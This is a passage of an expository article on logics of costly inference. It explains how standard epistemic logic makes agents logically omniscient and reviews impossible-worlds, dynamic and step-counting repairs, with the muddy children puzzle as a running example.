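# Logics of costly inference: impossible worlds, timed reasoning and dynamic epistemic logic

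## Why standard logics of knowledge leave out the work of reasoning

Logics of costly inference are formal systems for agents who must use time, memory or attention to work out what follows from what they know. They belong to epistemic logic, the philosophical logic of knowledge and belief. G. H. von Wright began the modern study of epistemic logic in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the interpretation that most logicians still use. On that interpretation, agents know all logical truths and everything that follows from what they know, however long the proof. This property is called logical omniscience. No human has it, and logics of costly inference are attempts to describe agents who can reason but lack it.

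### Knowledge as truth in every world the agent cannot rule out

On Hintikka's account, knowing something means having information that excludes every alternative in which it is false. The alternatives are possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be, and in which every logical consequence of a truth is also true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. A hen there would always cluck, and a dog there would never bark. Let p stand for "there is a hen in the yard" and q for "there is a dog in the yard". The four possible worlds are w1 with both animals, w2 with only the hen, w3 with only the dog, and w4 with neither. Suppose w2 is the actual world. Zoe hears clucking, which excludes w3 and w4, but she hears nothing that distinguishes w2 from w1. She knows that there is a hen because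 p is true at both of these worlds, but she does not know whether there is a dog, because q is true only at w1.

A model M of such a situation consists of a set of worlds, a relation R, and a valuation V that assigns to each atomic sentence the worlds at which it is true. To write wRu is to say that at w the agent cannot rule out u. Truth at a world then has four clauses, where ⊨ abbreviates "makes true":

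- M, w ⊨ p if and only if w is in V(p)
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at w
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at w
- M, w ⊨ Kφ if and only if φ is true at every world u with wRu

The conditional φ → ψ is short for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ). Logicians usually take R to be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, which yields the logic S5. An agent in S5 knows only truths, and she knows which things she knows and which she does not.

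### Where omniscience comes from

Suppose that an agent knows every sentence in some set, and that φ follows logically from the set. All the sentences in the set are then true at every world she cannot rule out, by the clause for K. Each of those worlds is logically closed, meaning that whatever follows from the truths at that world is also true there, so φ is true at all of them. She therefore knows φ, again by the clause for K. Only the middle step depends on logical closure, since the first and last just apply the definition of knowledge.

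Each of the special cases uses the same step. One case is knowledge of validities, the sentences true at every world of every model. If φ is valid, it is true at every world the agent cannot rule out, so she knows it. This argument relies on closure from the start, because tautologies are true at every world only if every world obeys the clauses for ¬ and ∧.

Closure under known implication is the principle (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ. If Zoe knows both φ and φ → ψ, both are true at every world she cannot rule out. By the truth conditions for the connectives, ψ is also true at each of those worlds, so she knows ψ. Closure amounts to applying modus ponens at each world, and Zoe does not have to make the inference herself. A proof from known premises can be written as a chain of such steps, but the semantics does not represent the chain's length.

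Closure under logical equivalence is the principle that if φ and ψ are equivalent, anyone who knows one knows the other. It holds in standard logics of knowledge because equivalent sentences are true at exactly the same possible worlds, and the clause for K depends only on the worlds at which a sentence is true. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) lists seven such principles, including that anyone who knows φ and knows ψ knows their conjunction, and that anyone who knows φ knows φ ∨ ψ.

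None of these derivations depends on any property of R. Dropping transitivity, for example, removes the assumption that people always know what they know, but the agents remain logically omniscient.

Standard logics of knowledge give odd results when applied to actual thinkers. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic would know all its theorems. If mathematical truths are necessary, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true at all worlds or false at all worlds. Solaki observes that every agent would then already know the right answer, though the problem was still unsolved in 2017. Adults also sometimes lose at tic-tac-toe, a game so small that a strategy that avoids losing follows from the rules with little work. Artemov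 and Kuznets (2014) see only one explanation for such a loss, that the adult is not logically omniscient.

Hintikka noticed the problem himself. He wrote that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", and he proposed to read the logic as describing what is defensible given a person's knowledge, whether or not the person realises it. Later defenders compared the idealisation to a frictionless plane in physics. On this view, fallibility slows reasoning down, but reasoning eventually settles at perfect rationality. Solaki replies that nobody has given a reason to think it ever settles, since new information keeps arriving. Others defend omniscience as a norm for rational agents, but they have to answer Hintikka's own remark that logic shows which conclusions we may draw from our premises, not which ones we ought to draw.

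The idealisation does no harm in some uses, such as asking what information a set of observations contains. It fails when the question depends on what somebody cannot work out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give an example from computer security, where one may want to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large composite number. A logically omniscient adversary would know the factors on seeing the number.

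### What an announcement changes

So far nothing happens in these models. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) is a family of logics that adds operators for actions that change what agents know, and interprets each one by transforming the model. The simplest action is the public announcement. The formula [ψ!]φ means that φ is true after the announcement of ψ, and its clause is

M, w ⊨ [ψ!]φ if and only if either ψ is false at w, or M<sup>ψ!</sup>, w ⊨ φ

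where M<sup>ψ!</sup> is the model left over after deleting every world at which ψ is false. Deletion is the right response only under two assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) makes explicit: the announcement is true, and everybody accepts it without question.

Suppose a neighbour tells Zoe, truthfully, "If the hen is in the yard, the dog is not." This announcement deletes w1, so only w2 remains of the two worlds she could not tell apart. There is no dog at w2, so Zoe now knows that there is no dog. To reach this conclusion, she had to combine the conditional she heard with its antecedent, which she already knew. In the model, however, hearing the conditional and drawing the conclusion are a single event.

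Announcing a sentence does not always make it known. "There is no dog, and Zoe does not know it" is true at w2, and its announcement makes it false, because Zoe then knows that there is no dog. Logicians keep track of such effects with reduction axioms, equivalences that rewrite a formula about the result of an action as a formula about the situation before it. The one for knowledge is

[ψ!]Kφ ↔ (ψ → K[ψ!]φ)

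Read from left to right, the axiom means that if the agent knows φ after a true announcement of ψ, then she knew beforehand that φ would hold after it. With similar axioms for the other connectives, one can eliminate announcements from any formula step by step. This method depends on the agents' omniscience, because what they know now already determines what they will know after an announcement, with no reasoning in between.

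### Belief and revisable knowledge

Deletion is too drastic for information that may turn out wrong, and K is too strong for most of what people ordinarily claim to know. A plausibility ordering is a ranking of worlds by how likely the agent takes them to be. Logicians write w ≥ u for "w is no more plausible than u". The ordering is reflexive and transitive, any two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart are comparable, and there is no infinite sequence of ever more plausible worlds, so that a set of most plausible ones always exists. Three attitudes then have the following clauses, which Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019), in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, take over from earlier work by Baltag and Smets:

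- Kφ is true at w if φ is true at every world the agent cannot tell from w.
- □φ is true at w if φ is true at every world at least as plausible as w.
- Bφ is true at w if φ is true at the most plausible of the worlds the agent cannot tell from w.

B stands for belief, and the box for revisable knowledge, which the literature calls defeasible knowledge. If Zoe thinks dogs rarely get into the yard, w2 is more plausible to her than w1. At w2 she believes, and has revisable knowledge, that there is no dog, but she does not know it in the sense of K. At w1 she has the same belief, but it is false. She lacks revisable knowledge there because w1 is as plausible as itself and has a dog in it.

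Revisable knowledge also requires more than true belief, because it must survive any true information about the facts. Let an agent rank three worlds x, y and z from most to least plausible, let φ be true at x and z but not at y, and let z be the actual world. She believes φ because it is true at x, and φ is in fact true. Suppose she then learns a further truth that excludes x but not y. World y becomes the most plausible and she gives up φ, so her true belief was not revisable knowledge.

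These refinements make the standard account much subtler about error and evidence, but they don't address inference. Each of the three clauses requires φ to be true throughout some set of possible worlds, and the argument for omniscience works for any such set. As Solaki and colleagues note, these agents still know or believe everything that follows from what they know or believe. They cannot hold inconsistent beliefs either, since no possible world makes both φ and ¬φ true.

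### Two muddy children

The muddy children puzzle is the usual example of public announcement, and we can use it to count the inferences that standard logics leave out. In a group of children, some have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but her own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy", and then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if she is muddy. The children answer simultaneously, truthfully and aloud. If k of them are muddy, they all say no to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy ones say yes to the k-th.

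Suppose there are three children, a, b and c, and only a and b are muddy. There are eight worlds, one for each possible set of muddy children, and the actual world is {a, b}. Child a sees mud on b and none on c, so she cannot tell {a, b} from {b}. Similarly, child b cannot tell {a, b} from {a}. The father's statement deletes the world in which nobody is muddy. If only one child were muddy, she would now know it, because she would see two clean faces. All three answer no to the first question, so everyone learns that none of them knew, and this deletes {a}, {b} and {c}. With {b} gone, a knows that she is muddy, and with {a} gone, so does b. Both say yes to the second question. Child c still cannot tell {a, b} from {a, b, c}, so she says no, but the other two answers delete every world except {a, b}, and she learns that she is clean.

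A child who had to work this out would need to reason roughly as follows, where a is the reasoner.

1. Suppose I am clean. Then b sees no mud on anyone.
2. Child b has heard that at least one of us is muddy. Ruling out me and c, she concludes that she is the one, and she says yes.
3. So if I am clean, b does not say no.
4. So if b says no, I am muddy.
5. She did say no. So I am muddy.

In the possible-worlds solution, child a does none of this reasoning. The conditionals in lines 3 and 4 are equivalent and therefore true at the same worlds, so the transposition from one to the other changes nothing in the model. The modus ponens in line 5 is automatic because knowledge is closed under known implication. *The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) singles out these two inferences and treats each as requiring effort from the child. Line 2 also involves reasoning, since child b has to carry out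 an elimination and a has to know that b can do so. The logic guarantees both, because it is valid that b's knowledge is closed under consequence, and a knows all validities. *Epistemic actions as resources* makes the related point that the children can reach the correct conclusion only by taking into account what the others can deduce.

The burden of reasoning grows with the number of muddy children. *Tool support for reasoning in display calculi* (2016) proves the general solution, and the proof is checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In one instance, a hundred muddy children all know they are muddy after 99 rounds of "I don't know". Solaki agrees with Parikh's older argument that people, let alone children, may well fail to reach the textbook outcome.

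### Evidence, sentences and inferences

An agent can fail to know something for different reasons, and the standard model represents only one of them, a lack of evidence. Zoe lacks evidence about the dog, since w1 and w2 both fit everything she has heard. No amount of thought would help her, but she could find out by looking over the fence. The relation R represents this lack of evidence, and announcements supply what is missing.

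People may also never have considered the sentence in question. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who knew that his country could avoid a war with France. Let p be that sentence and q be "England can avoid a nuclear war with France". Then p is equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), so by closure under equivalence William knew the longer sentence too. But he had no concept of nuclear war. According to Kubyshkina and Petrolo, he could have told that q ∨ ¬q holds if shown the formula, but he was in no position to begin the deduction. The standard models cannot express this, because the modeller fixes the atomic sentences at the outset and every agent has all of them.

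A common repair attaches to each world w an awareness set A(w), a list of sentences that determines which implied sentences the agent holds explicitly. In the version that Halpern and Pucella review, the agent knows φ at w if φ is true at every world she considers possible and φ is in A(w). This handles William's case well, because his list contains no sentence about nuclear weapons.

Awareness is less help with child a just after everyone has said no. Her evidence is complete, since what she has seen and heard excludes every world in which she is clean. She understands the sentence "I am muddy", because her father has just asked her about it. But she has not yet drawn the inferences in lines 4 and 5. If we left the sentence out of her awareness set until she had drawn them, the model would be right at each moment, but only because the modeller had done her reasoning and edited the list to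 match. Solaki objects to arbitrary lists on similar grounds, because they make agents fallible without making them competent. The other obvious option is to change the closure step itself by letting agents entertain impossible worlds, which are scenarios whose truths are not closed under logical consequence. That blocks every derivation of omniscience given above, but it does not yet determine what a can work out from what she knows, or how much effort it will take her.

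## Impossible worlds and the problem of choosing which to admit

Hintikka answered the omniscience objection in 1975, in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (reprinted 1989). His starting point was four claims that cannot all be true, which Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, restates roughly as follows:

1. An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every world she cannot rule out.
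2. Some agents know a sentence without knowing everything that follows from it.
3. A sentence is logically true if and only if it is true at every logically possible world.
4. Every world that an agent cannot rule out is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the fourth claim. He argued that people who do not follow out all the consequences of what they know must reckon with options "which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic but has never seen a proof of some theorem cannot rule out a world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false, even though no such world is logically possible. The first claim is unchanged, so knowing something still means excluding the alternatives to it, but there are now more alternatives to exclude.

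### Urns that change between draws

Hintikka wanted to admit only impossible worlds whose inconsistency a competent everyday logician could miss. To construct them, he treated the evaluation of a quantified sentence as a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. One player draws for each "every" and tries to make the sentence false, and the other draws for each "some" and tries to make it true. The sentence is true if the second player has a winning strategy. In an ordinary world the urn has the same contents at every draw, but Veikko Rantala supplied models in which individuals may disappear between draws.

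In an example adapted from Jago, the urn contains two people. Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because the only person Bob knows is Bob, who does not know Ann. Establishing this takes three draws. If Ann disappears before the third draw, that draw can only produce Bob, and the sentence is true. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws and is true whether or not Ann later disappears. An agent who can handle only two nested quantifiers therefore cannot tell the changing urn from the ordinary one. Hintikka assigned each agent a depth d and counted a world as possible for her if its urn keeps its contents for the first d draws.

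Jago objects that the urns affect only quantifiers, so agents still know every tautology of propositional logic and every propositional consequence of what they know, including the conclusion of the muddy child's final modus ponens. Depth is also a doubtful measure of competence. A mathematician who proves a theorem with n nested quantifiers must have a depth of at least n, so she also counts as knowing every shallower consequence of what she knows, even those unrelated to her theorem.

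### Truth as a list

Rantala's *Impossible Worlds Semantics and Logical Omniscience* (1982) is the usual reference for a much more permissive construction, which does away with the urns and lets the modeller decide the truth of each sentence separately. Combining the definitions in Wansing, in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief*, and in Halpern and Pucella, we can say that an impossible-worlds structure M for one agent consists of

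- a non-empty set W of possible worlds and a separate set I of impossible worlds
- the relation R as before, except that it may now hold between worlds of either kind
- the usual valuation V of atomic sentences, for the possible worlds only
- a function C that assigns to each impossible world a list of sentences, of any complexity.

At a possible world, the clauses for atomic sentences, ¬ and ∧ are the usual ones. The clause for knowledge also keeps its form, but it now covers both kinds of world:

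M, w ⊨ Kφ if and only if M, u ⊨ φ for every u in W or I with wRu

At an impossible world u there is a single clause for all sentences:

M, u ⊨ φ if and only if φ is in C(u)

At an impossible world u, p ∧ q may be true when p is not, and p and ¬p may both be true. A formula is valid if it is true at every possible world of every structure. Impossible worlds are excluded from this definition because every sentence fails to be true at some impossible world, so including them would leave no formula valid. With this definition, p ∨ ¬p is valid but K(p ∨ ¬p) is not. The logic of the facts is still classical, and the impossible worlds only represent what the agent has failed to exclude.

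One possible world w and one impossible world u are enough to model the muddy child just before her last step. Let p be "b said no" and q be "I am muddy". Both are true at w, the actual world. The list at u contains only p and p → q. At w, the child cannot rule out either world.

| Sentence | At w | At u | Does she know it at w? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | listed | yes |
| p → q | true | listed | yes |
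| q | true | not listed | no |
| p ∧ (p → q) | true | not listed | no |
| p ∨ ¬p | true | not listed | no |

The third row is the result we wanted. She knows both premises but not the conclusion, although the conclusion is true at every possible world she cannot rule out. We did not aim for the results in the last two rows, where she does not know the conjunction of her two premises or a simple tautology. We could add those sentences to the list at u, but the definition does not require it.

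### If any list may be a world

Halpern and Pucella review a theorem showing how little the definition restricts what an agent can know. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, there is a structure with one possible and one impossible world in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in F. The impossible world is the only one she considers, and its list of true sentences is F. F may contain p ∧ ¬p but not p, or it may be empty. So no principle specific to knowledge is valid in these structures, and the valid formulas are those of propositional logic with each Kφ treated as an atomic sentence. If we require that the agent never rule out the actual world, as in the child's model, she can know only truths, but she still need not draw any inference from them.

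The main objection to impossible worlds is that, if they may contain any sentences whatever, they don't guarantee that an agent can draw even trivial inferences. Ordinary people miss remote consequences of their beliefs but not usually immediate ones, and we rely on this when we explain what they do. In an example from Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, you see heavy snow outside, believe that if it snows heavily you should wear a winter jacket, and put on the jacket. Your two beliefs and your wish to stay well explain this only if you can also put the beliefs together. Bjerring and Skipper's proposed test for this competence is that if q follows trivially from what an agent believes, she can immediately answer yes when asked whether q.

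Wansing would not count this as a defect. He regards "knows" as a descriptive term, like an ordinary predicate in first-order logic. First-order logic has no laws specific to "is taller than", and anyone who wants such laws states them as a separate theory. Similarly, a modeller who wants competent agents can restrict the lists. For example, if every impossible world that lists φ and φ → ψ must also list ψ, then (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ is valid again. This is a fair defence, but the modeller still has to find restrictions that give the agent some competence without giving her too much. Bjerring remarks in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that knowing a suitable class of worlds exists among all the arbitrary ones doesn't help unless we also have a method for picking it out.

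One popular restriction requires impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, often a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Agents are then no longer omniscient about classical logic, but they still know every consequence of their knowledge in the weaker logic, however long the derivation. Bjerring and Skipper point out that the restriction also misdescribes many bounded reasoners. A computer program that searches for classical proofs, for example, reasons classically but has too little time to derive every consequence.

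The philosopher Max Cresswell suggested that nothing impossible happens at such worlds, and that words like "not" have a different meaning there. Jago replies that first-year logic students can easily tell whether a symbol follows the classical truth table. They could therefore rule out every world where it does not, so on Cresswell's account they would know all the classical tautologies, which is doubtful.

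### If every easy step is guaranteed

Suppose instead that we admit only worlds that are closed under every one-step inference, so that whenever the premises of a rule are true at a world, the conclusion is too. Take such a world where p, p → q, q → r and r → s are true. Modus ponens requires q to be true there, then r, and then s. So s must be true even though deriving it takes three steps and we required closure only under single steps.

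A derivation of φ from some premises is a sequence of lines, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier lines by one application of a rule. Suppose a world is closed under single applications of the rules. If the premises are true there, so is the first derived line, hence also the second, and so on down to φ. The world is therefore closed under derivations of any length. If the rules are complete for classical propositional logic, an agent who considers only such worlds is omniscient about that logic. Bjerring and Skipper present this result for worlds closed under n steps, for any n ≥ 1, and note that it does not depend on worlds. An agent who believes everything that follows in one step from any of her beliefs believes everything that follows from them.

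If we try to avoid the collapse by applying the rules only once, to an initial stock of sentences, the agent can still miss immediate consequences of what she knows. Bjerring has something like this single application in mind when he says that a competent agent who knows (A ∧ B) ∧ C will not fail to know C but may fail to know A. But the step that gives her C also gives her A ∧ B, so if she doesn't know A, she has missed an immediate consequence of something she knows. The same problem arises wherever the process stops short of full closure.

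Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, considers whether people miss consequences of their beliefs because of how they store them. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the inconsistency because the beliefs belonged to different fragments of his mind, which were active on different occasions. If each fragment is a set of ordinary possible worlds, an agent can miss a conclusion because its premises are in separate fragments. Jago accepts that this happens, but says it cannot be the general explanation. Someone halfway through a hard derivation may have all the premises written on the page. The fragment theory implies that once she has conjoined them, she has every consequence without further inference. The muddy child is in the same position,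 since she has both premises in mind and only has to use them.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

Bjerring requires only that no admitted world be one a competent agent could immediately dismiss, which is weaker than requiring closure under easy steps. In 2013 he proved that even this requirement is too strong if worlds must also settle every question.

He identifies worlds with sets of sentences in a language with ¬ and →, defines the other connectives from these two, and considers only propositional logic. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if an explicit contradiction, a pair A and ¬A, can be inferred from it with at most one application of a rule. Any other inconsistent set is subtly inconsistent. Thus {A, A → B, ¬B} is blatant, because modus ponens gives B. The set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C} is subtle, because it takes two applications to reach C. The rules are those of a standard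 natural deduction system, with three stipulations: that one step takes a conjunction to both of its conjuncts, that one step takes ¬(A → B) to both A and ¬B, and that an agent recognises the pair A and ¬A as contradictory without any inference. The theorem says that no collection of worlds satisfies all of the following:

- (R1) Some of the worlds are impossible, meaning that their sentences are inconsistent.
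- (R2) None of the worlds is partial, so that for every sentence A, either A or ¬A is true at each world.
- (R3) None of the worlds is blatantly impossible, meaning that no blatant inconsistency is true there.

Trying to build a world around the subtle set shows why. By R2, the world must contain either B → C or ¬(B → C). If it contains B → C, one step of modus ponens with B gives C, which contradicts ¬C. If it contains ¬(B → C), one step from A and A → (B → C) gives B → C, again a contradiction. The set was subtle only because it left out the intermediate conclusion B → C, and a world that settles every question must contain either that conclusion or its negation.

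To prove this in full, suppose that a non-partial world contains none of these patterns: A with ¬A; A and A → B with ¬B; or ¬(A → B) with either ¬A or B. Each is a blatant inconsistency under the stipulated rules. Because the first pattern is absent and the world is not partial, it contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every A. Because the others are absent too, it contains A → B exactly when it lacks A or contains B. These are the truth-table conditions for ¬ and →. If we call an atomic sentence true when the world contains it, an induction on sentence length shows that every sentence in the world is true under this assignment, so the world is consistent. Every inconsistent non-partial world therefore contains at least one of the patterns, and a competent agent could dismiss it in a single step.

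The stipulations matter less than they seem to. With more ordinary rules, refuting the patterns takes a few steps instead of one, but the theorem still holds if we count as blatant anything that can be refuted in a few steps. The theorem depends mostly on R2. Bjerring keeps R2 partly because it is standard and partly to separate worries about inconsistent worlds from worries about partial ones, but he regards giving it up as the most promising way out. The child's model already gives up R2, since the list at u is consistent but includes neither q nor ¬q. If we had to complete the list, adding q would make the child know that she is muddy, and adding ¬q would make u blatantly impossible.

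Bjerring does not think partial worlds are an easy remedy. It seems a minimally rational agent would rule out a world at which A ∧ B is true and every other sentence lacks a truth value, because she would expect A to be true there too, along with obvious logical truths such as A → A. Some partial worlds must therefore be excluded for being too partial, and he leaves open how to decide which.

### Worlds whose impossibility is not obvious

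Jago (2009), in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, had already proposed sorting impossible worlds by their distance from obvious impossibilities, which any competent speaker rejects without inference. Examples are "0 = 1", round squares and explicit contradictions. A world's distance is the smallest number of inference steps that lead from the sentences true there to one of these impossibilities. We expect rational people to dismiss the worlds at short distances, but not the remote ones. If a world at some distance is a genuine option for an agent, so is every world at a greater distance. Jago thinks there is no clear cut-off, because obviousness is vague, and he prefers to treat worlds as genuine options to a degree between 0 and 1.

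This ranking also explains how a proof can be informative, since learning a logical truth may exclude impossible worlds that the agent had not ruled out. But Bjerring's theorem shows that the ranking needs partial worlds. Without them, every impossible world is within a step or two of an explicit contradiction, so none is remote enough to admit.

Jago's 2013 paper makes the gaps explicit by defining a world as a pair of sets, the sentences it represents as true and those it represents as false. A sentence may belong to neither. A world's rank is the number of nodes in the smallest proof tree showing that the sentences in the first set cannot all be true while those in the second are all false. The proofs use one pair of rules for each connective and no lemmas. A consistent world has no such proof, so its rank is infinite. A world where A and A → B are true and B is false has rank 3. A world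 where A, B and A → (B → C) are true and C is false has rank 5.

Suppose we admit only the worlds with rank above 3. No admitted world makes A and A → B true and B false, but some make both premises true and leave B without a truth value. Jago uses these gaps to avoid the collapse. He calls a conclusion a trivial consequence of some premises if no admitted world makes the premises true and the conclusion false, which is weaker than requiring the conclusion to be true. Trivial consequences do not chain together. With the cut-off at 3, B → C follows trivially from A and A → (B → C), and C follows trivially from B and B → C, but C does not follow trivially from A, B and A → (B → C).

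An agent may therefore fail to know a trivial consequence of what she knows. Jago calls this an epistemic oversight, and he thinks that every agent who is not omniscient must have some. Yet it seems irrational to have any particular one. He compares the puzzle to asking how many sweets a party guest must take to be greedy. Taking three is not greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. In a long derivation, the agent clearly knows the premises and clearly does not know the conclusion, but nobody can say at which line she stops knowing.

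Jago models this vagueness by pairing each agent's set of accessible worlds, the ones she cannot rule out, with a family of alternative sets. A statement is determinately true when it is true on all the alternatives. If no accessible world makes φ false, one alternative leaves out the impossible worlds where φ has no truth value. Suppose an agent determinately knows some premises and φ follows trivially from them. Then no accessible world makes φ false, so she knows φ on at least one alternative, and it is never determinate that she fails to know it.

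On this view, until the muddy child takes her last step, it is indeterminate whether she knows that she is muddy. That is somewhat plausible, because she would probably say yes if asked. It is harder to accept as a description of her partway through the argument, when she has written down line 4 but not line 5. Jago acknowledges the difference between such explicit belief and the implicit belief that a question would bring out, and his theory is about implicit belief. It specifies which failures we may attribute to a rational agent, but it does not describe her reasoning.

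### From one state to the next

Bjerring and Skipper conclude from the collapse that competence cannot consist in already believing every easy consequence. Asking the child whether she is muddy prompts her to infer q, and she moves from a state in which she believes p and p → q to one in which she also believes q. Competence is then her ability to make such a transition, so a semantics for it has to relate one belief state to another. Bjerring and Skipper's framework does this by counting the steps the agent can take.

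In the state we described, the child can rule out neither w nor u. If drawing the inference eliminates u, as an announcement would eliminate a possible world, only w is left, and she is omniscient again because w is logically closed. If we instead replace u with another impossible world that lists p, p → q and q, she now knows that she is muddy but still does not know p ∧ q, which seems right after a single use of modus ponens. Both states are legitimate impossible-worlds structures, and the definition gives no reason to treat one rather than the other as the result of her inference. The model also needs a rule for how each step changes the worlds she considers, and something to determine how many steps she can take.

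## Counting the steps an agent can take

Duc had described reasoning as a move from one state of knowledge to another before Bjerring and Skipper did. His 1997 paper, *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, criticised the usual strategy of weakening the logic of knowledge until omniscience disappears. However weak the remaining principles are, some real agents will violate them, and by that point we can conclude very little about what anyone knows. Duc proposed changing the form of the principles instead, so that an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference will know the conclusion if she thinks hard enough, rather than knowing it already.

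### Knowledge after some course of thought

Duc first considered having a separate operator for each inference rule. Suppose an agent knows φ ∧ (φ → ψ). In a standard logic of knowledge she also knows φ ∧ ψ. For a real agent, we can say only that she may come to know φ ∧ ψ by splitting the conjunction, applying modus ponens, and joining φ to ψ, in that order. But the same logic has many equivalent sets of rules, so any choice among them would be arbitrary, and often we care only about where the agent ends up. Duc therefore settled on one operator for all reasoning. The formula ⟨F⟩φ means that φ is true after some course of thought, which is a finite series of one or more unspecified inferences. Its dual [F]φ means that φ is true after any course of thought. For a single agent, the main axioms are

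- Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ) → ⟨F⟩Kψ
- Kφ → φ
- Kφ → [F]Kφ, if φ is persistent
- ⟨F⟩Kφ, if φ is an instance of one of three standard axioms of propositional logic
- [F]φ → [F][F]φ

The first axiom replaces closure under known implication. The third means that the agent forgets nothing while she reasons. It applies only to persistent sentences. Sentences like "I don't know whether I am muddy" are excluded because the muddy child may know now that this is true, but her own reasoning will make it false. For the same reason, Duc rejects the principle that an agent who does not know φ can always learn by introspection that she doesn't know it.

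No standard form of logical omniscience is a theorem of this logic. An agent may know φ ∧ ψ without knowing φ, and at a given moment she may know no logical truths. Yet if φ → ψ is provable in propositional logic, then Kφ → ⟨F⟩Kψ is a theorem.

1. She can work out any theorem of propositional logic, so after some thought she knows φ → ψ.
2. She still knows φ at that point, because φ is persistent.
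3. More thought gives her ψ by modus ponens, so ⟨F⟩⟨F⟩Kψ is true.
4. By the last axiom on the list, two courses of thought in a row count as one, so ⟨F⟩Kψ is true.

The fourth step discards the length of the derivation. A million-line proof and the child's last modus ponens both end in a single ⟨F⟩, so the logic cannot express that one is harder than the other. Its agents are not omniscient now, but they can derive every propositional consequence of what they know.

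Duc also conceded that without an intuitively acceptable semantics, it was unclear whether the axioms yielded every valid formula. Natasha Alechina and Thomas Ågotnes later supplied models for which the logic is sound and complete. However, these models take the set of sentences an agent knows as given and do not explain her knowledge in terms of worlds.

### An operator for each rule

Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, went back to the idea that Duc had set aside. (Rasmussen is the Mattias Skipper who later wrote with Bjerring.) The formula ⟨MP⟩<sup>μ</sup>φ means that φ is true after some application of modus ponens at cost μ, where μ is a natural number that we can think of as the time the inference takes. This makes it possible to distinguish long deductions from short ones. It also allows for agents who lack some of the rules, whereas Duc's axioms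 equip everyone with a complete proof system for propositional logic. The modeller adds one axiom for each rule the agent can use. Leaving out the costs and some details, the axiom for modus ponens is

Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ) → ⟨MP⟩Kψ

With similar axioms for double negation elimination (DN) and conjunction introduction (CI), Rasmussen proves

K¬¬φ ∧ K(φ → ψ) → ⟨DN⟩⟨MP⟩⟨CI⟩K(φ ∧ ψ)

The agent removes the double negation to get φ, applies modus ponens to get ψ, and then conjoins the two. The formula records which rules she used and in what order. If the superscripts are restored, it also records the resources each step uses, but the superscripts are only labels because no axiom compares them with the resources the agent has.

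Rasmussen left the semantics for later work. Solaki objected that without a semantics we cannot tell why these axioms are the right ones. One of them, Succession, is wrong. It states that if φ is true after one series of inferences and ψ is true after another, then φ ∧ ψ is true after carrying out both series in turn. Rasmussen allows a series to be empty. Suppose the muddy child knows p and p → q but has not yet inferred q. She knows q after modus ponens, but she does not know q after the empty series. By Succession, after modus ponens she both knows q and does not know it. No sensible model makes a contradiction true after an inference, so we could keep the axiom only by denying that she was ever ignorant of q. Her knowledge would then be closed under modus ponens again, which the logic was meant to avoid.

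Solaki built two kinds of models for logics like Rasmussen's and found that the Succession axiom fails in both. It fails because of sentences about what the agent does not know, which reasoning can make false. In the first kind of model, the axiom is valid when restricted to sentences of the form Kφ, which remain true after further reasoning.

### Replacing worlds with their expansions

Rasmussen had sketched a semantics in which an inference leads from one model to another, much as an announcement does, and the models include impossible worlds. Bjerring and Skipper carried out this plan, but for belief instead of knowledge and with a count of steps instead of named rules. In their framework, Bφ means that φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, with no plausibility ordering.

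They describe an agent's logical ability by a set of inference rules, written ℛ to distinguish it from the accessibility relation R, and the number n of rule applications she can easily perform. A sentence is a trivial consequence of others if she can derive it from them with at most n applications of rules in ℛ. If ℛ contains only modus tollens, then ¬p is the only trivial consequence of p → q and ¬q, however large n is, though a complete set of rules may give many more.

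The models are the permissive impossible-worlds structures of the previous section, in which an impossible world is just a list of sentences. Bjerring and Skipper add the requirement that every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences be the list of some impossible world, so that the worlds they need always exist. They then define an n-expansion of an impossible world u as an impossible world whose list

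- contains everything on u's list, and
- contains nothing that cannot be derived from u's list within n steps.

For instance, let u list p → q and ¬q, and let ℛ contain modus tollens and conjunction introduction. Adding ¬p to the list gives one 1-expansion of u, and adding ¬q ∧ ¬q gives another. The world u is also an expansion of itself, since the agent might infer nothing. A possible world's only expansion is itself, because everything that follows from its truths is already true there.

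An agent usually considers several worlds possible, and each may have several expansions. A choice picks exactly one expansion for each world. If one world has the expansions u₁ and u₂ and the other has only v, there are two choices, {u₁, v} and {u₂, v}. The clause for the new operator is

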